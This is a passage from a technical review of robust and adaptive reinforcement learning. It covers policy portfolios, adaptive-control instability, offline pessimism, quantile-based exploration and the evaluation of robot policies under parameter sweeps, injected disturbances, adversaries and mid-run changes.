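The argument for robustness alone assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics and that a single policy can do well on the whole set. Enlarging the set makes the first assumption more likely to hold but the second less likely. Derman and colleagues showed an extreme case in 2019, using a simulated rover on a 10-by-10 grid. Each step towards the goal had a nominal probability of 0.005 of ending the run in failure. They trained a robust agent against 15 failure probabilities drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. The agent learned to avoid moving towards the goal, and never reached it even at the nominal probability.

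A designer can instead keep the large set and cover it with several policies. Each policy in a *portfolio* is fixed, and a simple rule chooses among them in deployment. Engelen and colleagues, who proposed this in August 2026, build a portfolio in four steps:

1. Divide the range of possible dynamics into cells, and compute the best policy for the middle of each.
2. Calculate how far each policy falls short of the best one in every cell.
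3. Group policies with similar shortfalls, and keep one from each group.
4. In deployment, treat these policies like the arms of a gambling machine. Repeatedly run the one that could still plausibly be the best, and update the estimate of its return.

The earlier example of the slipping actuator shows why a few policies can be enough. A calibration fails with probability equal to the square of its distance from the unknown slip p, so the worst-case regret falls quickly, from 1/4 with one calibration to 1/16 with three and 1/64 with five. Placement also matters, since two calibrations at 1/4 and 3/4 achieve the same 1/16 as three.

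These figures assume that the controller already knows which calibration is best. For a portfolio Π, the worst-case regret is

max over P in U of [ V*_P − max over π in Π of V_P(π) ],

and the inner maximum picks the best member for free. In practice, the controller has to find it. Suppose that p is 1/2, so that the single calibration would have been perfect. Trying each of the five calibrations once then causes 0.625 failures on average, and the controller gains nothing in return. A larger portfolio has a better guarantee but takes longer to search, as the data-centre experiment showed.

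Checking a portfolio's guarantee is also hard. Engelen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given portfolio's regret stays below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial stays at or below zero for every allowed choice of real numbers. This is true even under rectangularity, because a portfolio fails only if all its members do badly under the same dynamics, so the worst outcome can't be chosen separately for each action. Choosing the best portfolio of a given size is harder still for general uncertainty sets, and its exact difficulty under rectangularity is an open question.

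These results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method works in every case, but they do not rule out useful approximations. Engelen and colleagues built portfolios for four simulated problems on a laptop, taking between 44 seconds and 46 minutes. They estimated the regret from 1,000 randomly drawn dynamics, so the true worst-case regret may be higher than they reported.

### Adaptation that destabilizes a stable machine

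A learner that can't represent the true dynamics may do worse than one that never learns. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that the adaptive controllers of the time contained a part with infinite gain, so a limited input could produce an unlimited response. A steady oscillation in the command at the wrong frequency could be enough to destabilize the system.

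Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, work through the example with numbers. The plant's output x should follow a target x_m. The controller sends the command u = θx + 1.5r, where r is the operator's instruction, and adjusts θ by the rule

dθ/dt = −(constant) × x × (x − x_m).

If the actuator responded instantly, θ = −1 would make the output match the target exactly. The real actuator lags by about 0.13 seconds, which the controller's model leaves out. Even with this lag, the system is stable if θ stays fixed at any value between −17 and 0.

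The problem arises when the instruction oscillates about two and a half times a second. At that frequency, the plant and the actuator together delay the response by half a cycle, so the output swings down when the instruction swings up. No value of θ can correct this, but the rule keeps making θ more negative, which enlarges the swings and pushes θ down further. In Hussain and colleagues' simulation, θ drifted for about 23 minutes before it reached a limit of −16.7 that they had imposed. When they removed the limit, adaptation made the system unstable, even though almost any moderate fixed setting would have controlled it.

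A test that was short or used a different instruction could easily miss this failure. When the instruction oscillated at half the frequency and with a slightly larger amplitude, θ never came near the limit.

When a journal published Rohrs and colleagues' paper in 1985, an editor's note said the counterexample had already provoked years of discussion. A commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström followed the paper. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, some engineers addressed the problem by requiring instructions varied enough to keep the learner well informed, while others changed the adaptation rule.

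Hussain and colleagues change the rule by limiting θ, and they prove that this keeps the system bounded for any bounded instruction and a class of unmodelled lags. Setting the limit requires some knowledge of the lag, because a limit beyond −17 would have allowed the instability. The designer therefore still needs something like an uncertainty set. A bounded system may also still perform poorly. With a large constant instruction, the system stayed bounded, but θ repeatedly reached the limit, moved away and returned.

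Learned controllers can have a milder form of this problem, as when several of the methods compared with RoboAda made an unchanged robot worse.

### Caution that blocks later adaptation

Caution in training can also make an agent harder to adapt. In offline reinforcement learning, most algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this is the wrong aim when the agent will keep learning after deployment. A policy that almost never takes an action has almost no chance to discover that the action is good. Further training may not help. The paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning in language models often reweights behaviours a model already has and seldom finds new ones. It calls for offline training that produces an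 agent that remembers what has happened, still tries uncertain actions and corrects its mistakes.

The paper answers three objections from critics. The first is that pessimism is needed because offline algorithms overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, and that it also suits dangerous settings. Ni and colleagues accept that moderate pessimism may be necessary, but point to recent results in which planning further ahead also controlled overestimation. The second objection is that offline training need only provide a stable starting point, since later training can handle adaptation. They find this reasonable where experience is plentiful, but not where it is scarce or costly. The third is that many offline methods already use memory or planning. They reply that these methods are usually still restricted to behaviour found in the data.

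*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. It explains that pessimism blocks compensation for a fault when an algorithm keeps the policy close to a dataset of ordinary commands, because the algorithm can't be expected to learn the much larger commands a weakened motor may need.

Ayabe and colleagues trained simulated robots offline on expert data, then fine-tuned them for a million steps without the pessimistic penalty. The faults made each joint's command up to 30% too strong or too weak (50% for the four-legged Ant), and they used a search algorithm to search for the most harmful combination. Each cell in the table gives the score without a fault, then the score with one. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

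| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned with faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |
| From scratch with faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |

The offline policies coped badly with faults, as the argument against pessimism predicts. But they were a better starting point than no training, which supports the view that adaptation can come later. At 50 steps a second, however, a real robot would need more than five hours to collect a million steps of experience, much of it with deliberately faulty commands. The experiment also doesn't compare pessimistic offline training with a less pessimistic version, so it doesn't show how much the pessimism slowed the later learning.

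The Hopper's score without a fault fell from 111.1 to 84.3. Most of this loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than from making the policy robust, because fine-tuning without faults also lowered the score, to 88.5. A schedule that made faults more frequent only as the policy improved gave scores of 100.2 without a fault and 87.9 with one after the same number of steps.

### Letting the data set the level of caution

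In 2019, Derman and colleagues tried to make an agent's caution depend on its experience. Their agent updates a belief about the dynamics after each episode and centers its uncertainty set on the average of that belief. The set therefore moves with the data, although its radius stays the same. To choose an action, the agent adds a random amount to each action's robust value. This amount tends to be larger for actions it has seldom tried, so it sometimes tries an action that a purely cautious agent would always avoid.

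Derman and colleagues first tested their agent on a small problem with a safe action that gave a reward of 0.14 and three risky ones that gave 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. During the run, they changed p from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1 and finally to 0.9. A standard robust agent always took the safe action. If the four periods were equally long, an agent that always knew p would have averaged 0.495. Their agent collected more reward than one that explored in a similar way but didn't plan for the worst case.

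Rebuilding the set after each episode takes too much computation for larger problems, so the neural-network version keeps a fixed set and adds only the exploration. On the rover's grid, this version reached the goal at the nominal failure probability and, in some runs, at 0.2. In another test, the agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, and then the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25. The new agent recovered and reached the maximum reward, while the standard robust agent never regained its earlier score. Both agents used fixed sets, so this result is evidence that exploration helps but doesn't show whether updating the set does.

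More recent work changes the level of caution. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, May 2026), the agent has a belief about the dynamics, which gives a range of plausible values for each action. It judges the action by a chosen quantile of that range. At the 0.1 quantile, the agent believes with 90% probability that the true value is higher, so it is cautious. At the 0.9 quantile, it is optimistic, and actions it knows little about look attractive.

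Even at a fixed quantile, caution fades as data accumulate. After n tries of an action, the adjustment to its value is roughly

z × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and z is about −1.28 for the 0.1 quantile. Take the earlier choice between a safe action worth 7.5 and a risky one worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which has an average of 8 and a σ of 4. After 25 tries that match these odds, the agent values it at about 7.0, and it would need about 105 tries to value it above 7.5. But an agent that always prefers the safe action will never make those tries, so its caution never fades.

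Song and colleagues avoid this trap by raising the quantile over time. After the agent has made its k-th plan, it judges an action in a given state by the quantile

α = max { 1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k, α_min },

where r is the number of times it has tried that action there, divided by the average number over all states and actions. The constant δ sets the strength of the caution, and α_min limits it. With δ = 1, an action with an average number of tries has a quantile of about 0.47 at the hundredth plan and 0.76 at the thousandth. An action with a tenth of the average already has a quantile of about 0.95 at the hundredth plan, which encourages the agent to try it. Song and colleagues prove that the agent's total expected shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

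They tested the schedule on two kinds of problem, with 100 runs of each. In RiverSwim, the agent can collect a tiny reward at one end of a chain of states or move against a current towards a large reward at the other end. With six states, an agent fixed at the 0.1 quantile stayed near the start. With ten states, agents fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed there. The 0.5 quantile is close to neutral, so the agent needed some optimism, not just less caution, to cross the chain. The agent with the rising quantile reached the far end and had less regret than one that repeatedly drew a model from its belief and followed the best policy for that model.

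Caution helped in the other problem, a frozen lake with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The agents with fixed quantiles and the one with the rising quantile all had less regret than the agent that drew models from its belief. That agent sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Too much caution hurt here too, since the 0.1 quantile could do worse than 0.3.

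An agent should sometimes explore first and be cautious later, because information is most useful at the start, when the agent has the most time left to use it. On the fixed dry or icy floor, a robot that shuffles for 20 steps before trying a gait gives up 8 points and learns nothing, because the shuffle scores the same on both floors. Early caution makes more sense when the cautious actions also provide information, or when early estimates are poor enough to lead the agent into serious mistakes.

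The schedule also relies on two premises of the argument for using adaptation alone, that the dynamics stay fixed and that the agent can survive its mistakes. The agent's belief gives old and new data equal weight, so if the dynamics change late in a run, the agent may be confident and wrong. The agent also grows more optimistic about rarely tried actions, but an action that would destroy the robot remains just as dangerous however many times the agent has planned.

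## Testing under altered but constant conditions

Many robots operate under conditions that don't change during a run. A robot that leaves the factory with a heavier battery than planned keeps that battery, so its designers need to know how well its policy works at that weight. To test this, researchers usually take a trained policy, alter a condition, hold the alteration fixed for a whole episode and record the score.

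### Parameter sweeps

A *parameter sweep* repeats this test at many values of one physical quantity. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues multiplied the mass of every part of a simulated robot by a series of constants and ran the trained policy at each one, then did the same for friction. During training, mass and friction had stayed the same, and an adversary had slightly falsified the states that the robot reached. This training raised returns over a wider range of masses and frictions for three of the five robots, but it did little for the Half-Cheetah and a simulated humanoid.

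A sweep produces a curve, and evaluators usually want a single number. Here are two invented policies at four body masses:

| | Half mass | Nominal mass | 1.5 times | Double | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| Policy B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 61 | 50 |

Policy A has the better average and policy B the better worst case, but both measures depend on the range of masses tested. Adding a mass that neither robot can move would reduce both worst-case scores to 0. Stanton and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the curve, because such conditions add nothing to it. An average, however, also depends on how often each condition occurs. If half of all deployed robots had double the nominal mass and the other three masses were equally common, policy B would have the better average, at 57.5 to 50.

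The size of the loss is another possible measure, but a policy that loses a larger share of its return can still perform better, as in the earlier driving-simulator example. Percentages also depend on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Adding 100 points to every episode of fixed length would change neither policy's behaviour, but it would halve policy A's loss at double mass from 80% to 40%. Returns can also be negative, which is how Wibowo and colleagues calculated a 103% loss for a method called CURL on altered road layouts in the same driving simulator. An absolute loss avoids these problems, but it still favours poor policies because they have less return to lose. It is safest to report the raw scores next to any percentage.

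### Packer and colleagues' comparison in 2018

Varying one quantity at a time can miss harmful combinations, such as a heavy load with weak motors. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten values for each of three quantities make 1,000 cases. In 2018, Packer and colleagues instead drew combinations at random to compare ordinary training with methods designed for robustness or adaptation.

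"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm called the Acrobot, holding a pendulum upright, and walking 20 metres with the Half-Cheetah and with a one-legged hopper. It measures success as the share of episodes in which the agent reached a set goal. Reward would have been a poor measure because a heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, which changes its reward even if it walks just as far.

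Each task had three versions. For the Half-Cheetah, the simulator drew these parameters at the start of each episode:

| | Fixed version | Random version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

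In the extreme version, every parameter is outside the random range at once, which excludes cases such as a robot with normal motors and an unusually dense torso.

Packer and colleagues trained two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, both on their own and combined with either EPOpt, which learns from the worst tenth of its episodes, or RL², whose recurrent network keeps its memory across two episodes in the same environment. They tried the ordinary algorithms and EPOpt with both a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and a recurrent one. Every method had 15,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes per task, and they repeated the experiment five times.

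The table gives average success rates in percent. "Default" means training and testing on the fixed version, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates on three harder tests: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
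|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
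| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalized better than the specialized methods. Even without a worst-case objective, varied training led the Half-Cheetah to adopt a more cautious gait. It leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made it slower but apparently harder to topple.

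EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network is a clear exception in the table. It had the highest interpolation score and also beat plain PPO on extrapolation. Its gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions. On the hopper, for example, interpolation rose from 40% to 81%. With A2C, EPOpt generally failed to learn even the fixed version, so those rows provide little evidence about whether planning for bad cases helps a policy that has learned the task.

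The extrapolation score also puts the specialized methods at a disadvantage, because two of its three tests use policies trained only on the fixed version. In that version, EPOpt's worst episodes differ from the others only by luck, and RL² has no differences between environments to learn from. The interpolation score is the fairer comparison for both methods.

Extreme conditions can be easier than the default ones. On the hill-climbing task, A2C with a feed-forward network scored 80% on default, 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues plotted the rewards and found that the extreme range contained many light cars with strong engines, which reached the top quickly. An evaluator can detect this by training a separate policy on the altered conditions and measuring its performance there.

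### Did RL² get a fair test?

RL² may have done poorly because it had too little training. It has to learn both the task and how to use its memory, and with 15,000 episodes it often learned neither. Its default score with A2C was 46%, while A2C with an ordinary recurrent network scored 81%. The default score is measured on the fixed version, which has only one set of dynamics, so a failure to adapt can't explain this gap.

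Packer and colleagues also varied how many episodes the network spent in each environment. RL² with A2C scored 65% on interpolation with one episode, 46% with two and 41% with five. More experience of an environment should help an agent that adapts, so longer histories probably made training harder. With one episode, RL² differs from recurrent A2C only in that its network also receives its past actions, its past rewards and a signal that the episode has ended. It still did worse than recurrent A2C, which Packer and colleagues took as a sign that RL² could not use the information in its history. But the shortfall was larger on the fixed version (14 points) than on the random one (7 points), which again suggests a general problem with training.

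RL² with A2C did learn the pendulum task, scoring 99.8% on interpolation. Recurrent A2C scored almost exactly 100%, so adaptation could hardly improve on that.

Later experiments support the objection, but only indirectly. Xie and colleagues trained recurrent policies for cancer treatment with PPO, the algorithm that did worst with a recurrent network in 2018. The policies learned well from about a million simulated patients, one per episode. These episodes have at most 65 steps, while Half-Cheetah's have up to 1,000, so the difference in total experience is smaller than the difference in the number of episodes. Kumar and colleagues' rapid motor adaptation also beat domain randomization in 2021, but its network learns from examples with known answers, which avoids much of the difficulty RL² had. Neither group reran RL² on the six tasks with more training. The 2018 results are therefore good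 evidence that RL² was hard to train, but weak evidence that adaptation doesn't help.

Later results for robust methods are mixed. In a 2026 test by Kim and Sreenath, a quadrotor crashed slightly more often with EPOpt than with plain domain randomization, much as the 2018 results would suggest, but it never crashed with their own worst-case method.

### Injecting disturbances

Evaluators can also disturb a robot's signals or push it without changing its body. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tested four algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) are ordinary algorithms. RARL trains against a learned opponent, and RAP trains against several so that the policy doesn't merely learn to beat one. Glossop and colleagues disturbed the sensor readings,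 the motor force or the pole, using five patterns: random noise, a sudden lasting offset, a brief jolt and two kinds of repeating wave.

The robust methods had no consistent advantage. PPO was at its best under lasting offsets in the motor force, with an almost perfect score up to 5 newtons. SAC did slightly better with small offsets but failed quickly as they grew. A brief jolt to the sensor readings hardly affected any policy, even when it was large, but a jolt to the motor force or the pole could bring the pole down.

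Glossop and colleagues then trained PPO and RAP with random noise. The policies trained without noise still did best in almost every case, even in noisy tests. Training with noise on the pole brought small gains at high noise levels, and training PPO for twice as long did not improve the result. This seems to conflict with the benefit Packer and colleagues found from varied training in 2018. The difference may be because their parameters stayed the same for a whole episode, so a policy could learn a gait that suited many bodies, whereas fresh noise at every step has no pattern to learn and makes the training signal less clear.

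*Robust Gymnasium*, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, makes such tests easier to repeat. It offers more than sixty tasks and lets evaluators disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be present in both training and testing, or only in testing. On the Half-Cheetah task, PPO's performance fell faster as the disturbance increased when it was present only in testing.

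The Half-Cheetah returns that Wibowo and colleagues reported come from the second kind of test. Without noise, PPO's return was 5,751.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Disturbances of equal numerical size can differ in difficulty. In the cart-pole task, an error of 0.1 is 10 centimetres in the cart's position, nearly 6 degrees in the pole's angle, and a tenth of a newton in the motor force, which is one-fiftieth of the offset that PPO tolerated. Random errors in a motor's force also partly cancel as the robot moves, whereas a false reading passes through the policy's network, which may turn a small error into a large wrong command.

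Dividing each noise level by the usual range of its signal would remove the difference in units, but it wouldn't make the disturbances equally likely. A joint sensor may be accurate to a fraction of a degree, while a worn motor may miss its target by a fifth. Comparing the errors that the actual sensors and motors are likely to make would be more useful to a designer.

Gu and colleagues also added noise to the reward, but only during training. Training at a noise level of 0.10 gave a return of 6,812 when the policies ran without noise, about 18% higher than training without noise. The experiment compares two ways of training, so it does not show how a finished policy copes with a disturbance.

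### Searching for the worst case

Random noise seldom hits a policy where it is weakest. When a language model chose the false observations for a simulated four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues found that PPO's return fell further than it did under random noise within the same limits. To estimate a policy's robust value, an evaluator can train an adversary for the purpose:

1. Set limits on what the adversary may change, which amounts to choosing the uncertainty set.
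2. Freeze the finished policy, and use reinforcement learning to train a new adversary whose reward rises as the policy's return falls.
3. Run the policy against the trained adversary in new episodes, and average the returns.

A policy trained against one adversary has to be tested against a new one, because it has learned to beat the first and the new one may find a weakness that the first missed.

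This method can only overestimate the robust value. Write P̂ for the dynamics that the adversary produces. They belong to the uncertainty set U, so

V_P̂(π) ≥ min over P in U of V_P(π) = V_rob(π).

The two sides are equal only if the adversary has found the worst dynamics. If the adversary's training stopped too early, the policy looks more robust than it is.

The inequality applies to true averages, but a score measured over a limited number of test episodes can be too high or too low. An evaluator who trains several adversaries and reports the lowest score will also tend to pick an unlucky set of episodes, and so should retest the policy against the strongest adversary in new episodes.

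Xie and colleagues tested their treatment policies in this way, and one result shows the problem. Under the existing rule for pausing treatment, patients went an average of 19.04 months without progression when the simulator varied tumour growth at random, and 19.13 months when an adversary controlled a tenth of the months. The true worst case can't be higher than the random average, because the adversary could also choose at random. Either the adversary missed the worst case or chance hid a small loss. The error is tiny here, but a weak adversary can reverse a ranking. If two policies have robust values of 45 and 40, and the adversaries reduce their scores only to 46 and 55, the less robust policy appears more robust.

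### Errors that inflate claims

The easiest way to get an impressive result is to test a policy on the disturbance used in training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained Half-Cheetah policies against false observations of various strengths. Policies trained at one strength did much worse against weaker or stronger attacks. Training with randomly chosen strengths gave broader protection. Their method, which weakens the attack wherever it would make the task hopeless, did better still at every strength they tested. A test at a single strength would have hidden most of these differences and favored the policy trained at that strength.

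Xie and colleagues guarded against this error by testing on 32 new variants of tumour growth as well as the 32 from training. The robust policies kept their advantage on the new variants when the adversary had controlled a quarter of the months in training, but lost much of it when the adversary had controlled every month. The best robust policy then led the nominally trained one by 7.6 months on the training variants but only 2.7 on the new ones. The new variants were probably not harder, since the nominally trained policy scored the same on both sets and continuous treatment did slightly better on the new set. The robust policy had apparently learned to withstand the particular variants that the adversary could choose in training.

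Another error is to mistake consistent failure for robustness. In the robotic-hand tests that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, VRL3 already failed under the mild change of colours, so a chart that started there would make it look unaffected by severe changes. Charts of this kind should include the policy's score in the training conditions and, if possible, the score of a policy trained for the altered conditions.

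Evaluators also generalize from results on one component of the environment to the rest. In the same tests, a method called PIE-G succeeded 65% of the time after a mild colour change and 60% after a severe one, but its success rate fell from 71% after a small camera movement to 16% after a large one. Another method, SGQN, was more sensitive to colour than to camera position. Its success rate fell from 62% to 32% as the colour changes became more severe, and from 73% to 51% as the camera movements became larger. Someone relying on a benchmark with only colour changes would therefore choose PIE-G over SGQN, even if their camera was likely to be knocked out of position.

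Robustness to one disturbance sometimes carries over in part to another. Xie and colleagues trained a treatment policy on altered tumour growth, without errors in the blood marker. When tested with such errors, it scored 38.65 months, about halfway between the nominally trained policy and the policy trained on those errors. The growth tests could not have predicted how much robustness would carry over.

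### Fixed policy or adaptation within the episode?

Even a careful test under constant conditions doesn't show how the policy achieved its score. A good result on ice may come from a fixed gait that suits every floor, or from a policy that detects the ice in the first second and changes its gait. The difference matters if the floor may change later, or if the robot must not make mistakes while it learns.

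To tell whether a policy adapts during an episode, an evaluator can compare its performance early and late in the episode and interfere with its memory. In the example of the dry or icy floor, these checks should distinguish the robot that always shuffles from the one that starts with the fast gait and switches between the fast gait and the ice gait whenever it scores 0.

| Check | Shuffling robot, either floor | Adaptive robot, dry floor | Adaptive robot, icy floor |
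|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the first step, then later | 0.6, then 0.6 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
| Points lost after erasing its memory | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Points lost after giving it a memory from the other floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two checks don't detect adaptation on the dry floor, because the adaptive robot's initial guess happens to be right. Evaluators should therefore run these checks under several conditions, including some that differ greatly from the nominal ones. The test suggested earlier, which gives the robot a memory from the other floor, reveals the adaptation on both floors.

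Early and late scores are harder to compare with real robots, because a runner that starts from a standstill will be faster after ten seconds whether or not it adapts. One remedy is to run two episodes in the same environment, returning the body to its starting position but keeping the policy's memory. As Packer and colleagues point out, a policy that remembers nothing from the first episode should do equally well in both. They scored only the second episode, so their results don't show whether RL² improved on its first. Comparing scores can also miss fast adaptation, since a policy that needs half a second to identify the floor will score about the same in the first ten seconds as in the last ten.

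Erasing the memory can also hurt a network that uses it only to track posture, as noted earlier, and a moving robot may stumble simply because its memory was never blank in mid-stride during training. To deal with both problems, the evaluator pauses the simulator and continues twice from the same physical state, once with a memory from another run on the same floor and once with a memory from a different floor, each recorded at the same point in the stride. If only the memory from the different floor hurts performance, the policy had adapted to the floor it was on, but if both hurt equally, the network was using its memory for something else.

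## Testing with a change during the run

If conditions stay constant during a run, an evaluator may have to interfere with a policy's memory to find out whether it adapts. Changing the conditions midway makes adaptation easier to detect. Just after the change, the policy has no experience of the new conditions, so its performance depends on how robust it is to them. Later improvement may come from what it learns about them.

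Suppose the dry floor from the earlier example freezes after 50 of 100 steps. The table gives the scores per step of three robots.

| | Last dry step | First icy step | Later icy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuffles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always uses the fast gait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with the fast gait and switches after scoring 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two robots behave identically on the dry floor and at the first icy step, so the test has to continue past that step to show that one of them learns.

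Improvement after a change does not prove learning, though, because a robot with a fixed policy can also stumble and then regain its balance.

### Measuring the drop and the recovery

In June 2026, Wibowo and colleagues proposed a set of measures for such tests. They first rescale performance M to run from 0 to 1:

Z = (M − M_low) / (M_high − M_low).

The evaluator picks the bounds M_low and M_high to suit the task. On a scale from −1,000 to 0, for example, a return of −100 becomes 0.9. The evaluator also chooses a time window on each side of the change and a recovery target, and uses the same ones for every method. Four measures then describe the response:

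- *Immediate impact* is the first reading after the change minus the last reading before it. The agent must not yet have learned from anything that happened after the change.
- *Minimum performance* is the lowest reading in the window after the change.
- *Recovery time* runs from the change to the first reading, at or after the minimum, that reaches the target.
- *End performance* is the last reading in the window.

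Recovery time is zero if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If performance does fall and doesn't reach the target again, the recovery time equals the length of the window. An average over several runs can therefore hide the difference between slow recovery and none, so evaluators should also report how many runs failed to recover. A single reading at the target counts as recovery, even if performance drops again straight afterwards.

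### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine most of these measures into a single *shift adaptation score*. Write Z_pre and Z_post for the average performance in the windows before and after the change, Z_min for the minimum, Z_end for the end performance, T for the recovery time and H for the length of the later window. The calculation starts by moving the later average part of the way towards the earlier one:

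Z_adj = Z_post − (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post) × (Z_post − Z_pre).

The score is then

√(Z_adj × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) × (1 − Z_end)].

The numerator increases with performance over the whole window and at its end. Slow recovery increases the denominator and so lowers the score, but less so if performance has risen far from its minimum or ends near 1. The score lies between 0 and 1 and excludes immediate impact, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately.

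Two invented policies show how it works, with a window of 100 steps and a recovery target of 0.8.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average after the change | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Recovery time | 40 steps | 100 steps (never reaches the target) |
| End performance | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Adjusted average, Z_adj | 0.746 | 0.712 |
| Numerator | 0.796 | 0.706 |
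| Denominator | 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.15 = 1.027 | 1 + 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Policy A's performance dropped a long way, then improved as it learned. Policy B's held at 0.75, then dropped to 0.70 and stayed there. Their average performance over the window was the same, but A scores much better, and the score does not reflect the reason to prefer B. If performance below 0.5 means that the robot is falling over, A may destroy the robot before it can recover.

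The better choice also depends on how long the new conditions last. If A averages about 0.83 over its last 60 steps, it must have averaged only about 0.51 over the first 40. B would therefore do much better if a similar change happened every 40 steps. If the conditions stay the same after the window ends, A does better by 0.15 at every step.

Much of B's low score comes from the recovery target. If B had stayed at 0.75, it would have needed no recovery and would have scored 0.75. If it had dropped to 0.74 and stayed there, it would have counted as failing to recover and scored only 0.59. With a target of 0.7, B's actual performance would score 0.71, and A's score could rise to at most 0.80.

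The formula also has perverse effects. If A had fallen only to 0.5 and everything else in the table had stayed the same, its score would drop slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77, because a larger rebound raises the score. If A had averaged 0.7 before the change instead of 0.9, its score would drop to 0.75, although it would have lost less. Wibowo and colleagues advise evaluators to report the parts alongside the score and to say whether the policy recovered, though a reader who has the parts hardly needs the score.

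### Three learning agents in a grid world

Wibowo and colleagues applied the shift adaptation score to their grid world, where an agent has to find a target among obstacles. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO agents for 250 episodes, changed one component of the environment and let them keep learning for another 150. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and reuses stored experience to learn, while A2C and PPO learn from fresh runs of the current policy. The table gives the average score over five runs, with a recovery target of 90% success.

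| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles began to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| The agent's view slid by one cell | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The agent started on a different side | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The program rounded the scores that decide the action | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Rewards changed | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, the change that harmed PPO most. By the end of the window after that change, DQN succeeded 91% of the time and PPO 40%. When the view slid, PPO ended at 90% and DQN at 61%. A test with only one of these changes would have given a misleading ranking. Some smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the scores varied widely between runs.

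The parts of the score are harder to interpret here than in the invented example. Each success rate was an average over the last 50 episodes, so a single episode could change it by at most 0.02. The measured immediate impacts therefore provide almost no information about what the agents could withstand. They all lie between −0.020 and 0.004, even for changes that later cut success by more than half.

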